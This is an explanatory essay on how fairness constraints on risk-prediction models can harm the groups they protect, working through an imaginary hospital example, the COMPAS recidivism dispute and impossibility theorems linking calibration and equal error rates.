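# When fairness constraints make predictions worse for the groups they protect

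## How a fairness constraint can hurt the group it protects: terms and a worked example

Hospitals, banks and courts use statistical models to predict who has undiagnosed diabetes, who will repay a loan, and who will commit a crime if released before trial. A fairness constraint is a rule that designers, regulators or lawmakers impose on such a model, or on the decisions people make with it, for the sake of fairness. Some constraints forbid the use of race or sex. Others require that every group receive a benefit at the same rate, or that errors be equally common in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) cites a bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 that would have required equal error rates from the tools judges use before trial. The protected group is the group the rule is meant to benefit.

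*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that constraints of all these kinds often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups, and sometimes for everybody. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and much depends on what "worse" means. The mechanism is arithmetic, which the following example shows with two imaginary groups of patients.

### One threshold, two groups

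Suppose a hospital must decide whom to treat for a disease before anyone can confirm who has it. The hospital's model gives each patient a risk score, which estimates the probability that the patient has the disease. The model produces only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. Group A has 1,000 patients, 500 with a score of 0.8 and 500 with a score of 0.2. Group B, the protected group, also has 1,000 patients, 250 with a score of 0.8 and 750 with a score of 0.2.

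The scores are calibrated, which means that they match the actual rates of disease. In both groups, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 have the disease, as do 20% of those who score 0.2. Group A therefore has 400 + 100 = 500 sick patients, and group B has 200 + 150 = 350. A group's base rate is the share of its patients who have the disease, here 50% for A and 35% for B.

Doctors treat everyone whose score is at least 0.5, a cut-off called the decision threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, hold that a threshold should be set on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of an unnecessary treatment. In their example, a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours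 for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so reasonable people can differ widely. In the imaginary hospital, a threshold of 0.5 means that treating a healthy patient does exactly as much harm as treating a sick one does good.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, treated | 400 | 200 |
| Sick, missed | 100 | 150 |
| Healthy, treated | 100 | 50 |
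| Healthy, not treated | 400 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 50 of 650 = 7.7% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 150 of 350 = 42.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 200 of 250 = 80% |

The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the hospital flags for treatment. The false negative rate is the share of sick people whom it misses. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick. Equalised odds requires the false positive and false negative rates to be the same in A and B. At this hospital, both rates differ between the groups.

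A sick patient in B is more than twice as likely to go untreated as a sick patient in A, even though the doctors applied one threshold to scores that mean the same thing in both groups. This gap, which looks like discrimination, comes from the mix of patients. Three quarters of group B have the low score, so a larger share of its sick members have that score too. Several theorems show that when base rates differ, imperfect scores cannot, in general, be calibrated and also give equal error rates.

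To say what a change in treatment costs, one needs a common scale for good and harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a simple formula:

expected gain from treating a patient = risk × benefit − cost

Suppose treatment gives a sick patient a benefit of 1 and does 0.5 of harm to everyone treated, sick or healthy. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds harm ÷ benefit = 0.5, which is why the hospital uses that threshold. Treating a patient with a score of 0.8 gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, and treating a patient with a score of 0.2 loses 0.3. The net benefit is the sum over everyone treated, or the good done by correct treatments minus the harm done by unnecessary ones. Group A gets 500 × 0.3 = 150 units and group B gets 250 × 0.3 = 75.

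Medical statisticians mostly use a slightly different scale, which adds 1 for each correct treatment and subtracts t ÷ (1 − t) for each unnecessary one, where t is the threshold. With t at 0.5, using that scale would double every figure here and leave every comparison the same.

### Two ways to close the gap

Suppose the hospital now has to miss the same share of sick patients in both groups. One way is to lower B's false negative rate to A's 20%. B has 350 sick patients, so the hospital may miss only 70 of them and must find 80 more. Those 80 are among the patients with a score of 0.2, of whom one in five is sick. The doctors cannot tell which, so they have to treat about 400 more people. Each of these treatments loses 0.3 units on average, so group B loses about 120 units, more than the 75 it was gaining before. The extra treatments reach 80 sick people but also 320 healthy ones, which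 raises B's false positive rate from 7.7% to 57% and opens a gap in false positive rates between the groups.

The hospital can also leave B alone and raise A's false negative rate to 42.9%. It then withholds treatment from about 143 of A's high-risk patients, about 114 of whom are sick. Group A loses about 43 units, and group B gains nothing because its patients' treatment doesn't change. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is open to a separate moral objection. This repair loses fewer units in total than the other one, even though it does nothing for B, so a constraint shouldn't be judged by its total loss alone.

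The 120 units depend on the value placed on a missed case. If the benefit of treating a sick patient were five times the cost of treatment instead of twice, the right threshold would be 0.2, and treating B's low-risk patients would break even. If the benefit were larger still, the doctors should treat everyone in both groups. Someone who finds B's missed cases intolerable may therefore be objecting to the threshold. But this objection is also a reason to lower the threshold for A's low-risk patients, who have the same risk.

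The loss also depends on using the existing scores. Suppose a further test could identify 100 patients with a risk of 0.8 among B's 750 low-score patients. Treating those 100 would find the 80 extra cases, close the gap by bringing B's false negative rate to 20%, and add 30 units of net benefit.

Worse information can harm a group even when the scores stay calibrated. If the model could no longer tell B's patients apart and gave all 1,000 of them a score of 0.35, the scores would still be calibrated, because 35% of the group is sick. But nobody in B would reach the threshold, and the group would lose all 75 of its units. In the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's scores may be calibrated even though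 it turns away creditworthy people.

### Inputs, training and decisions

The two repairs above change the decisions and leave the scores untouched. A constraint can also act earlier, on the information that goes into a model or on how the model learns.

The simplest constraint is to leave race or sex out of a model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes it as the first idea that comes to mind and warns that other inputs may reveal the missing attribute, as a name often reveals gender. Leaving the attribute out can also make predictions less accurate when it carries information about risk. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues fitted models of diabetes risk to a US health survey of about 18,000 adults, taking 1.5% as the risk above which a blood test is worth having. Their race-unaware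 model, which uses only age and body mass index, gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with an index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, so the patient goes without a test, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. The model gives a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9% when the real figure is 1.3%, so that patient has a test that is not worth having. Leaving out sex can cause similar errors in court, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records and a score that ignores sex overstates their risk.

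**Training.** A model learns by adjusting itself until its prediction error on past cases is as small as possible. Designers can add a penalty for differences between groups, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that sets how much the gap matters. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, studied penalties of this kind, including one for violations of equalised odds. In the imaginary hospital, a penalty on the gap in missed cases might lead to a model that gives 400 of B's low-risk patients a score of 0.8. The doctors keep their threshold of 0.5 and treat them. Of the 650 patients in B who now have a score of 0.8, only 280 are sick, or 43%. The cost to B is again 120 units, but this time nobody has touched the threshold, and a doctor looking at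 a patient's score has no means of noticing.

A constraint on decisions leaves the scores as they are and varies the threshold by group. With only two possible scores, the hospital would need a lottery among B's low-risk patients to treat exactly 400 of them; with finer scores, it could move the cut-off. In the diabetes data, a model that uses race, with a single threshold of 1.5%, misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could equalise both rates at 0.7% by testing White patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. Equalising the rates this way denies tests to Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5%, members of a minority group who could expect to benefit from testing.

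These routes overlap. Pfohl and colleagues attribute the usual loss from constraints such as equalised odds to some mix of shifted thresholds, miscalibration and poorer fit, and note that miscalibration also effectively shifts the threshold. For example, in a diabetes model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues examine, which does not use race, a nominal threshold of 1.5% corresponds to an actual threshold of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. A hospital that left out race to treat everyone alike would in practice hold Asian patients to a stricter standard.

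### Scores, decisions and outcomes

Critics who say a fairness constraint made a group worse off may mean that the group's scores became less accurate, that decisions about its members changed, or that its members ended up sicker, poorer or in jail. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Scores can get much worse while every decision stays the same. If the imaginary model gave B's patients 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, it would be badly miscalibrated, but the same 250 people would still score above 0.5. Standard training aims at overall fit, while clinical decisions may depend on particular thresholds. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) try to remove this mismatch by training directly for net benefit. Decisions can also change while the scores stay the same, as in both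 of the hospital's repairs.

A changed decision may matter a great deal or hardly at all. A patient whose risk is just above the threshold loses almost nothing by missing treatment, because the threshold is the point where the benefit of treatment equals its cost. In the diabetes example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test under the race-unaware model. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, estimates that using race raised the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%, with similarly small gains in each racial group. Across all patients, 94% had the same recommendation with or without race in the model, and those whose recommendation changed were mostly close to the threshold. The calculation assumes that the cost of testing and the benefit of detection are the same for everyone,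 so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Still, it shows that less accurate scores alone don't tell us whether a group is worse off.

We cannot answer that question from accuracy figures, however good they are. Van Calster and colleagues similarly argue that good calibration does not show that a medical model should be used. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a model comes into use. The answer depends on what the hospital did before. If it treated nobody, group B started at 0, and would rise to 75 with the single threshold or fall to −45 with the 400 extra treatments. If it treated everybody, B started at −150, so even the rule with the extra treatments, which wastes 320 treatments on healthy people, would leave the group better off at −45, though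 120 units below the 75 that the same scores could have given it.

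## The theorems that set calibration against equal error rates

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was made by the company Northpointe and rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters got two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

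| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, score 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, score 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, score 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica took the gaps in the error rates as evidence of bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were wrongly flagged as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, an error that can keep someone in jail. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

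Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge outright. The company's case rested on the last row of the table. Among people with high scores, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend, so a high score meant much the same thing for everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed this and also found the scores roughly calibrated by race. COMPAS scores are ranks and not probabilities, so calibration here means only that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same rate of new arrests. (It did not hold by sex: women with high scores reoffended less often than men with high scores.)

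Both sides used the same data, and both did their arithmetic correctly. But according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters made a mistake in building their dataset that raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change with the mistake corrected, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

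### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the error rates could not have come out equal as long as a high score meant the same thing for both races. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate. The people whom the score rightly flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. The people whom it wrongly flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there must be (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every right one. Putting these together gives

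FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p), the odds of having the outcome, can differ on the right side of the equation. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate.

To see how large the effect is, suppose the imaginary hospital from the previous section has bought the further test for group B, so that it now misses 20% of the sick patients in each group, and 80% of the patients it flags in each group are sick. The base rates are still 50% and 35%.

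Group A: FPR = 0.50/0.50 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%

Group B: FPR = 0.35/0.65 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 10.8%

In group B, the hospital finds 280 of 350 sick patients and wrongly treats 70 of 650 healthy ones. In group A, it finds 400 of 500 and wrongly treats 100 of 500. A healthy patient in A is almost twice as likely to get a needless treatment, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The hospital could raise B's false positive rate to A's 20% by treating another 60 healthy patients in B. This would help nobody and would lower B's PPV from 80% to 68%.

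The identity also splits the COMPAS gap into three factors. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, the larger share of Black reoffenders whom the score flagged contributes 1.38, and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes 0.85. So the base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine how it would split between false positives and false negatives.

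A court that wants to reduce the imbalance has to give something up. It could keep PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculates that the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. It could instead equalise the false negative rates and let the false positive rates differ. Or it could equalise both error rates by using a different cut-off for each race and let PPV differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best choice in some cases. The court would then in effect require stronger evidence to flag a Black defendant. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants have now, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would go on to a new arrest, against 59% of flagged white defendants.

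Error rates matter to Chouldechova because courts act on the scores. If a high score added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 0.21 years, or about two and a half months, longer than white defendants who would not reoffend. This is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by a year. Even after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false positive were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. All of these figures rely on arrests to measure reoffending. In the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the comparison could mislead if police catch offenders of one race more often than the other.

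### The same conflict for scores

A flag carries less information than the score behind it, so one might hope that a well-designed score could escape the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it can't. They considered any method of giving people risk scores and asked for three things:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
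- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The requirements on average scores extend the idea of equal error rates. If every score were 0 or 1, the average score of people without the outcome would be the false positive rate.

The proof begins by adding up everybody's score. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores total 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. This works at every score, so the scores in a whole group must add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Now let y be the average score of the people with the outcome, and x the average score of the people without it. For a group with base rate p,

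(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. Two groups with different base rates lie on different lines, and the lines cross only where x = 0 and y = 1. At that point everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so the predictions are perfect. With the hospital's original scores, sick patients average 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B, while healthy patients average 0.32 and 0.25. No adjustment can make both averages equal across the groups unless it breaks calibration or makes the model perfect.

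Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the theorem. The other is equal base rates, where the two lines coincide. In that case a hospital could meet all three requirements by giving every patient the base rate as a score, though this wouldn't help it tell patients apart. A useful score may still fail the requirements even when base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most accurate score fails them, any score that passes must be less accurate.

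The theorem applies to scores whether or not they use race, and to human judges as well as computers. It doesn't establish which requirement to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. It also doesn't show that dropping one makes anybody worse off, because it doesn't model decisions or their consequences.

### When the requirements hold only roughly

Nobody needs exact equality in practice, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when we allow some slack. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose each requirement holds to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

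f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

With ε at 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, so the base rates must lie within 10.5 percentage points of each other or the predictions must be very good. With ε at 5%, f(ε) is 0.32, so the theorem places no restriction on groups whose base rates differ by up to 32 points. The COMPAS base rates differ by 12 points, so this version of the theorem restricts COMPAS only if the tolerance is about 1.2% or less.

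The line equation gives a more useful estimate. Suppose a calibrated score gives people with the outcome the same average, 0.6, in both groups. With the COMPAS base rates, the average scores of people without the outcome must then differ by about 0.16 between the groups. If the base rates were 50% and 48%, the difference would be only 0.03, which few people would object to. The conflict is serious when base rates are far apart and prediction is poor, and minor when the base rates are close enough or prediction is accurate enough.

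### Equalising one kind of error

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that a calibrated score that cannot equalise both kinds of error across groups can often equalise one, though they call the trade-off unsatisfactory. The designer chooses a single error measure to equalise, which can be the average score of people without the outcome (a kind of false positive rate), the average shortfall below 1 among people with the outcome (a kind of false negative rate), or a weighted sum of the two. Equalising two such measures at once is again impossible unless prediction is perfect.

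To equalise one cost, the designer finds the group in which it is lower and makes the predictions for that group worse. A computer picks some of its members at random, discards their scores and gives them the group's base rate instead. The scores remain calibrated, because a random sample of a group has the outcome at the group's base rate. The share of people who must lose their scores is

(cost in the other group − cost in this group) ÷ (cost if everyone in this group got the base rate − cost in this group)

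Suppose the designer wants sick patients in the imaginary hospital to have the same average shortfall in both groups. With the original scores, the shortfall is 0.32 in A and 0.457 in B, so A's predictions have to get worse. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 would raise its shortfall to 0.5, so the designer needs to replace (0.457 − 0.32) ÷ (0.5 − 0.32), or 76%, of A's scores. About 760 patients in A lose their own scores, and treating them at a risk of 0.5 brings no gain on average. Group A's net benefit falls from 150 units to about 36. Group B's stays at 75 and no more of its cases are found, so this is levelling down.

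Now suppose the designer worries about unnecessary treatment and wants healthy patients to have the same average score in both groups. That average is 0.32 in A and 0.25 in B. Because B's average is lower, this time B's predictions have to get worse. The same formula replaces 71% of B's scores with 0.35, which is below the treatment threshold, so those patients go untreated. B, the protected group, drops from 75 units to about 22, while A keeps its 150. A constraint that sounds as if it protects people from error can therefore take most of the benefit away from the protected group, depending on which error the designer equalises.

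Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method would make fewer errors overall, as long as the scores must stay calibrated and nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the higher error rate. Another method might distribute the errors differently within the group. They also object to deciding by lottery whose medical or criminal history should count.

Pleiss and colleagues got mixed results in their experiments. On heart disease data from 906 adults, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups already had nearly the same weighted error, so equalising it changed little. When they predicted who earns more than $50,000 and equalised the false negative rates of men and women, the gap in false positive rates grew. The method failed on COMPAS, because matching the false positive rate of Black defendants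 would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the base rate. The researchers conclude that the most meaningful improvement would come from better data on the group that the score predicts badly, which lowers that group's error rate without raising anyone else's.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors at one threshold

The theorems so far require calibration and equal error rates from the same object, either a score or a flag. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires calibration from the scores and equal error rates from the decisions that people make by applying one threshold to those scores. Both requirements can then hold even when base rates differ.

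To check whether a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at a threshold t, one looks for decisions that have equal error rates and meet two conditions in each group. At least a share t of the people placed above the threshold must have the outcome, and less than a share t of the people placed below it. Any such decisions can come from a calibrated score, because the designer can score everyone placed above the threshold in a group at the average risk of those people, and do the same for everyone placed below it. Such decisions are easier to find with better information about people and harder to find when the threshold is extreme.

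The hospital passes the test. With the original scores, the equal error rates that lose the least net benefit are a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 39%. To reach them, doctors treat only about 379 of the 500 high-risk patients in A, but all 250 high-risk patients and about 61 low-risk patients in B. In A, the new score is 0.80 for treated patients and 0.32 for untreated patients. In B, it is 0.68 for treated patients and 0.20 for untreated patients. Every score is calibrated, and doctors who use a threshold of 0.5 for everyone will produce equal error rates without looking at a patient's group.

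But both groups lose, with group A falling from 150 units to about 114 and group B from 75 to about 57. The 61 low-risk patients in B have the same score as the high-risk patients, so their doctors can't tell that treatment will probably do them more harm than good. The arrangement also depends on the threshold. If a doctor raised it to 0.7, nobody in B would get treatment. Requiring equal error rates at every threshold would make the original theorem apply again.

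Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that their method leaves predictive values unequal and generally makes decisions less accurate than they could be. They applied it to COMPAS and removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues reported, because equal errors at one cut-off are easier to achieve than equal averages across all the scores. In a lending example, their method earned the lender more profit and gave creditworthy applicants a better chance of a loan than leaving out sensitive information did. This is a good argument against withholding information, but it doesn't show that borrowers do better than they would with unconstrained scores.

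### When people respond to the rule

All of these results take the base rates as given. Sometimes, however, the rule changes how people behave. A taxpayer who expects an audit may be more honest. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose whether to comply with a requirement, knowing that an imperfect algorithm will then judge them. Complying has a private cost c, which varies from person to person, and a favourable decision is worth r. A person complies if

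c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and FPR is the chance for someone who doesn't. The designer first equalises these rates across groups, partly by random adjustment, and then changes r for one group until both groups comply equally often. The base rates are now equal, so a favourable decision also means the same thing in both groups.

This requires giving up equal treatment after the decision. Suppose compliance costs follow the same bell curve in both groups, but shifted one unit higher in the second, and TPR − FPR is 0.5. A favourable decision must then be worth two units more to the second group than to the first, perhaps through a larger reward or a heavier fine for failing. Stakes must be unequal whenever one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes can also work if the cost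 distributions cross at a suitable point.

The hospital can't use this solution, since patients who know a model will assess them still can't choose to be free of a disease. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal records for the same reason. Their model fits tax, regulation and benefits much better.

### Longer lists of criteria

Researchers on educational and employment tests had already found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of fairness conflicted, and more definitions have been proposed since. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) treat a fairness criterion as a comparison of averages, such as the share of each group that a model flags. They prove that if two groups' data differ in any way, no finite list of these criteria can guarantee that the groups are alike. A model may pass every test on the list and still fail another one. The proof represents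 the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion tests only one direction, so the arrow can always point in a direction that the list doesn't cover.

Unlike the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, this one holds even when base rates are equal. It is also weaker, because it shows only that some further difference exists, and that difference may be one that no reasonable person would call unfair, such as a slightly different spread of ages. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference became too small to measure once Smola and Smola chose the best two criteria, but these were mathematical constructions, not the criteria that courts or campaigners argue about.

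If a list of checks is long enough to cover everything about a score, the older theorems apply again. Smola and Smola consider three conditions: scores have the same distribution in both groups, scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same score means the same risk in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of them.

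They also worked out the least inequality a useful decision rule can produce when it doesn't have to be calibrated. The gap in the share of people flagged plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, where TPR is now the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags. For COMPAS, this minimum is about 3.5 percentage points, and the actual total is about 45. A court could therefore get much closer to equality on these measures with a rule that still predicts reoffending, if it accepted that a flag would be stronger evidence against a Black defendant than against a white one.

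## The case for equal error rates

According to ProPublica's figures, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to flag Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk as it was white defendants who did not reoffend. Defenders of equal error rates call this unfair even if a high score implies the same chance of reoffending for both races, because these defendants are alike in the one respect that could justify jail, whether they go on to reoffend. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) identifies the standard behind this view as equal treatment of people who are factually similar. Under this standard, a court should treat innocent people alike whatever their group, and guilty people alike too.

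Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, give a more general principle: people who are equal in the feature that justifies unequal treatment should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or sex. If that feature is whether a person will in fact reoffend, the principle yields equalised odds. But a poster on the same theory, *Fair equality of chances*, shows that the principle can also yield equal predictive values, if the decision is treated as the justifying feature and the true outcome as the good at stake. The principle therefore doesn't settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. To defend equal error rates, one still has to argue that treatment should depend on the true outcome, which no court can observe when it decides.

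*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) describes a case where equal error rates are a plausible requirement of fairness. A judge decides which prisoners to release on parole, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The expected harm to such a prisoner is the rate at which the judge makes this mistake, so equal error rates leave men and women equally well off. This result depends on ignoring harm to victims and averaging only over prisoners who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz accept that other models of harm might support other requirements.

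### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

The standard technical version comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They wanted to replace demographic parity, the rule that every group must receive favourable decisions at the same rate. A bank could satisfy that rule by lending to reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in another, as long as the percentages matched. The rule also forbids perfect predictions whenever the groups repay at different rates. Hardt and colleagues instead require that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction should not depend on the group:

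P(flagged | group A, outcome y) = P(flagged | group B, outcome y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0 this equalises false positive rates, and with y = 1 it equalises the share of true cases found, and so false negative rates. A perfect model always meets the requirement, which gets easier to meet as a model improves. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker rule, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favourable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default.

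### How the procedure works

Hardt and colleagues adjust the decisions without changing the trained model, using only each person's score and group. The designer first draws a ROC curve for each group, which plots the false positive rate against the share of cases found at every possible threshold. The imaginary hospital has only two scores, so each curve has three points.

| Patients treated | A: false positive rate | A: cases found | B: false positive rate | B: cases found |
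|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with a score of 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 7.7% | 57.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The designer then works out which other pairs of rates the hospital could reach. By choosing at random between two thresholds, the hospital can reach any point on the straight line between those thresholds' points on the curve. For example, treating a random half of A's high-risk patients gives a false positive rate of 10% and finds 40% of the cases. Each group's reachable rates therefore lie below the lines that join its points and above the diagonal, where treatment decisions are no better than random.

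Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the designer can choose only from the overlap between their two regions. The best choice is on the overlap's upper edge, at a point that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For the hospital, that point is where the two groups' lines cross, with the same rates as in the previous section (15% false positives and 61% of cases found). The hospital can reach this point with a lottery that gives each high-risk patient in A a 76% chance of treatment and each low-risk patient in B an 8% chance.

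Under equalised odds, no group can get better error rates than those attainable for the group that the model predicts worst. No rule based on score and group can take a group outside its own region, and equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point. At a false positive rate of 20%, for instance, the hospital could find 80% of the cases in A but only 63% in B, so it may find only 63% in A. Hardt and colleagues write that the model must "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". The hardest group can change with the false positive rate, and below 15% the hospital does worse in A than in B.

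Equal opportunity is less restrictive because only the share of cases found has to match across groups, while false positive rates can differ. With finely graded scores, one fixed threshold per group is enough, so no decisions have to be made at random. But for the hospital, the way to meet it that loses the least net benefit is the levelling down described earlier.

Hardt and colleagues tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits when at least 82% of borrowers avoid default. With a single threshold for everyone, the lender made 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. The lender made 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduced profit because the scores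 predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. The lender also became more cautious, so reliable borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

### Who pays for poor predictions

Under equal error rates, the group that is hardest to predict limits accuracy for every group. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and then members who would repay go without loans. If the lender must equalise error rates, its poor predictions for that group cost it money. It can collect better data to improve them, which the people it scores cannot do.

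The hospital example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose group B had only 100 patients, in the same proportions as before, and the hospital could buy the further test that identifies more of B's high-risk patients. Without a constraint, the test would add 3 units of net benefit. Under equalised odds it would add about 38, of which 36 would go to group A, because B's poor predictions would no longer restrict A's treatment. The incentive is weaker under equal opportunity, where predicting a group badly causes a smaller loss if the group is smaller.

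This argument works best when the decision maker bears the loss and can reduce it. A bank bears its own lost profit, but the hospital's lost units fall on its patients, in B as well as A, who go without good treatment until the test arrives. If no such test exists, they bear the loss indefinitely. Hardt and colleagues also reason about how companies would respond, without observing any that did. They recommend adjusting the decisions only when better features and more data are no longer an option, so the rule does the most good if companies invest because they expect it to be applied.

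### Why calibration may not be enough

A score can be calibrated and still be crude, as in redlining. Suppose that, in both groups, 90% of applicants from Northside would repay a loan and 60% of those from Southside would. A lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so it approves everyone in Northside and nobody in Southside. Of group A's 1,000 applicants, 800 live in Northside, compared with 200 of group B's 1,000.

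Group A has 840 applicants who would repay, and 720 of them, or 86%, get a loan. Group B has 660 such applicants, and only 180 of them, or 27%, get one. The score passes a calibration check, even if the lender ignored people's incomes in order to exclude group B, but comparing error rates reveals the problem. Equal error rates don't guarantee a careful score either, since a lender that approved applicants by lottery would also have them.

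The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a more basic criticism in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness mostly concerns what to do. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil suit but acquit him of a crime. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but a mistake is more serious in the criminal one. An exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's isn't necessarily unfair to men, because the errors might raise their grades. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and sees no good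 reason to judge algorithms differently.

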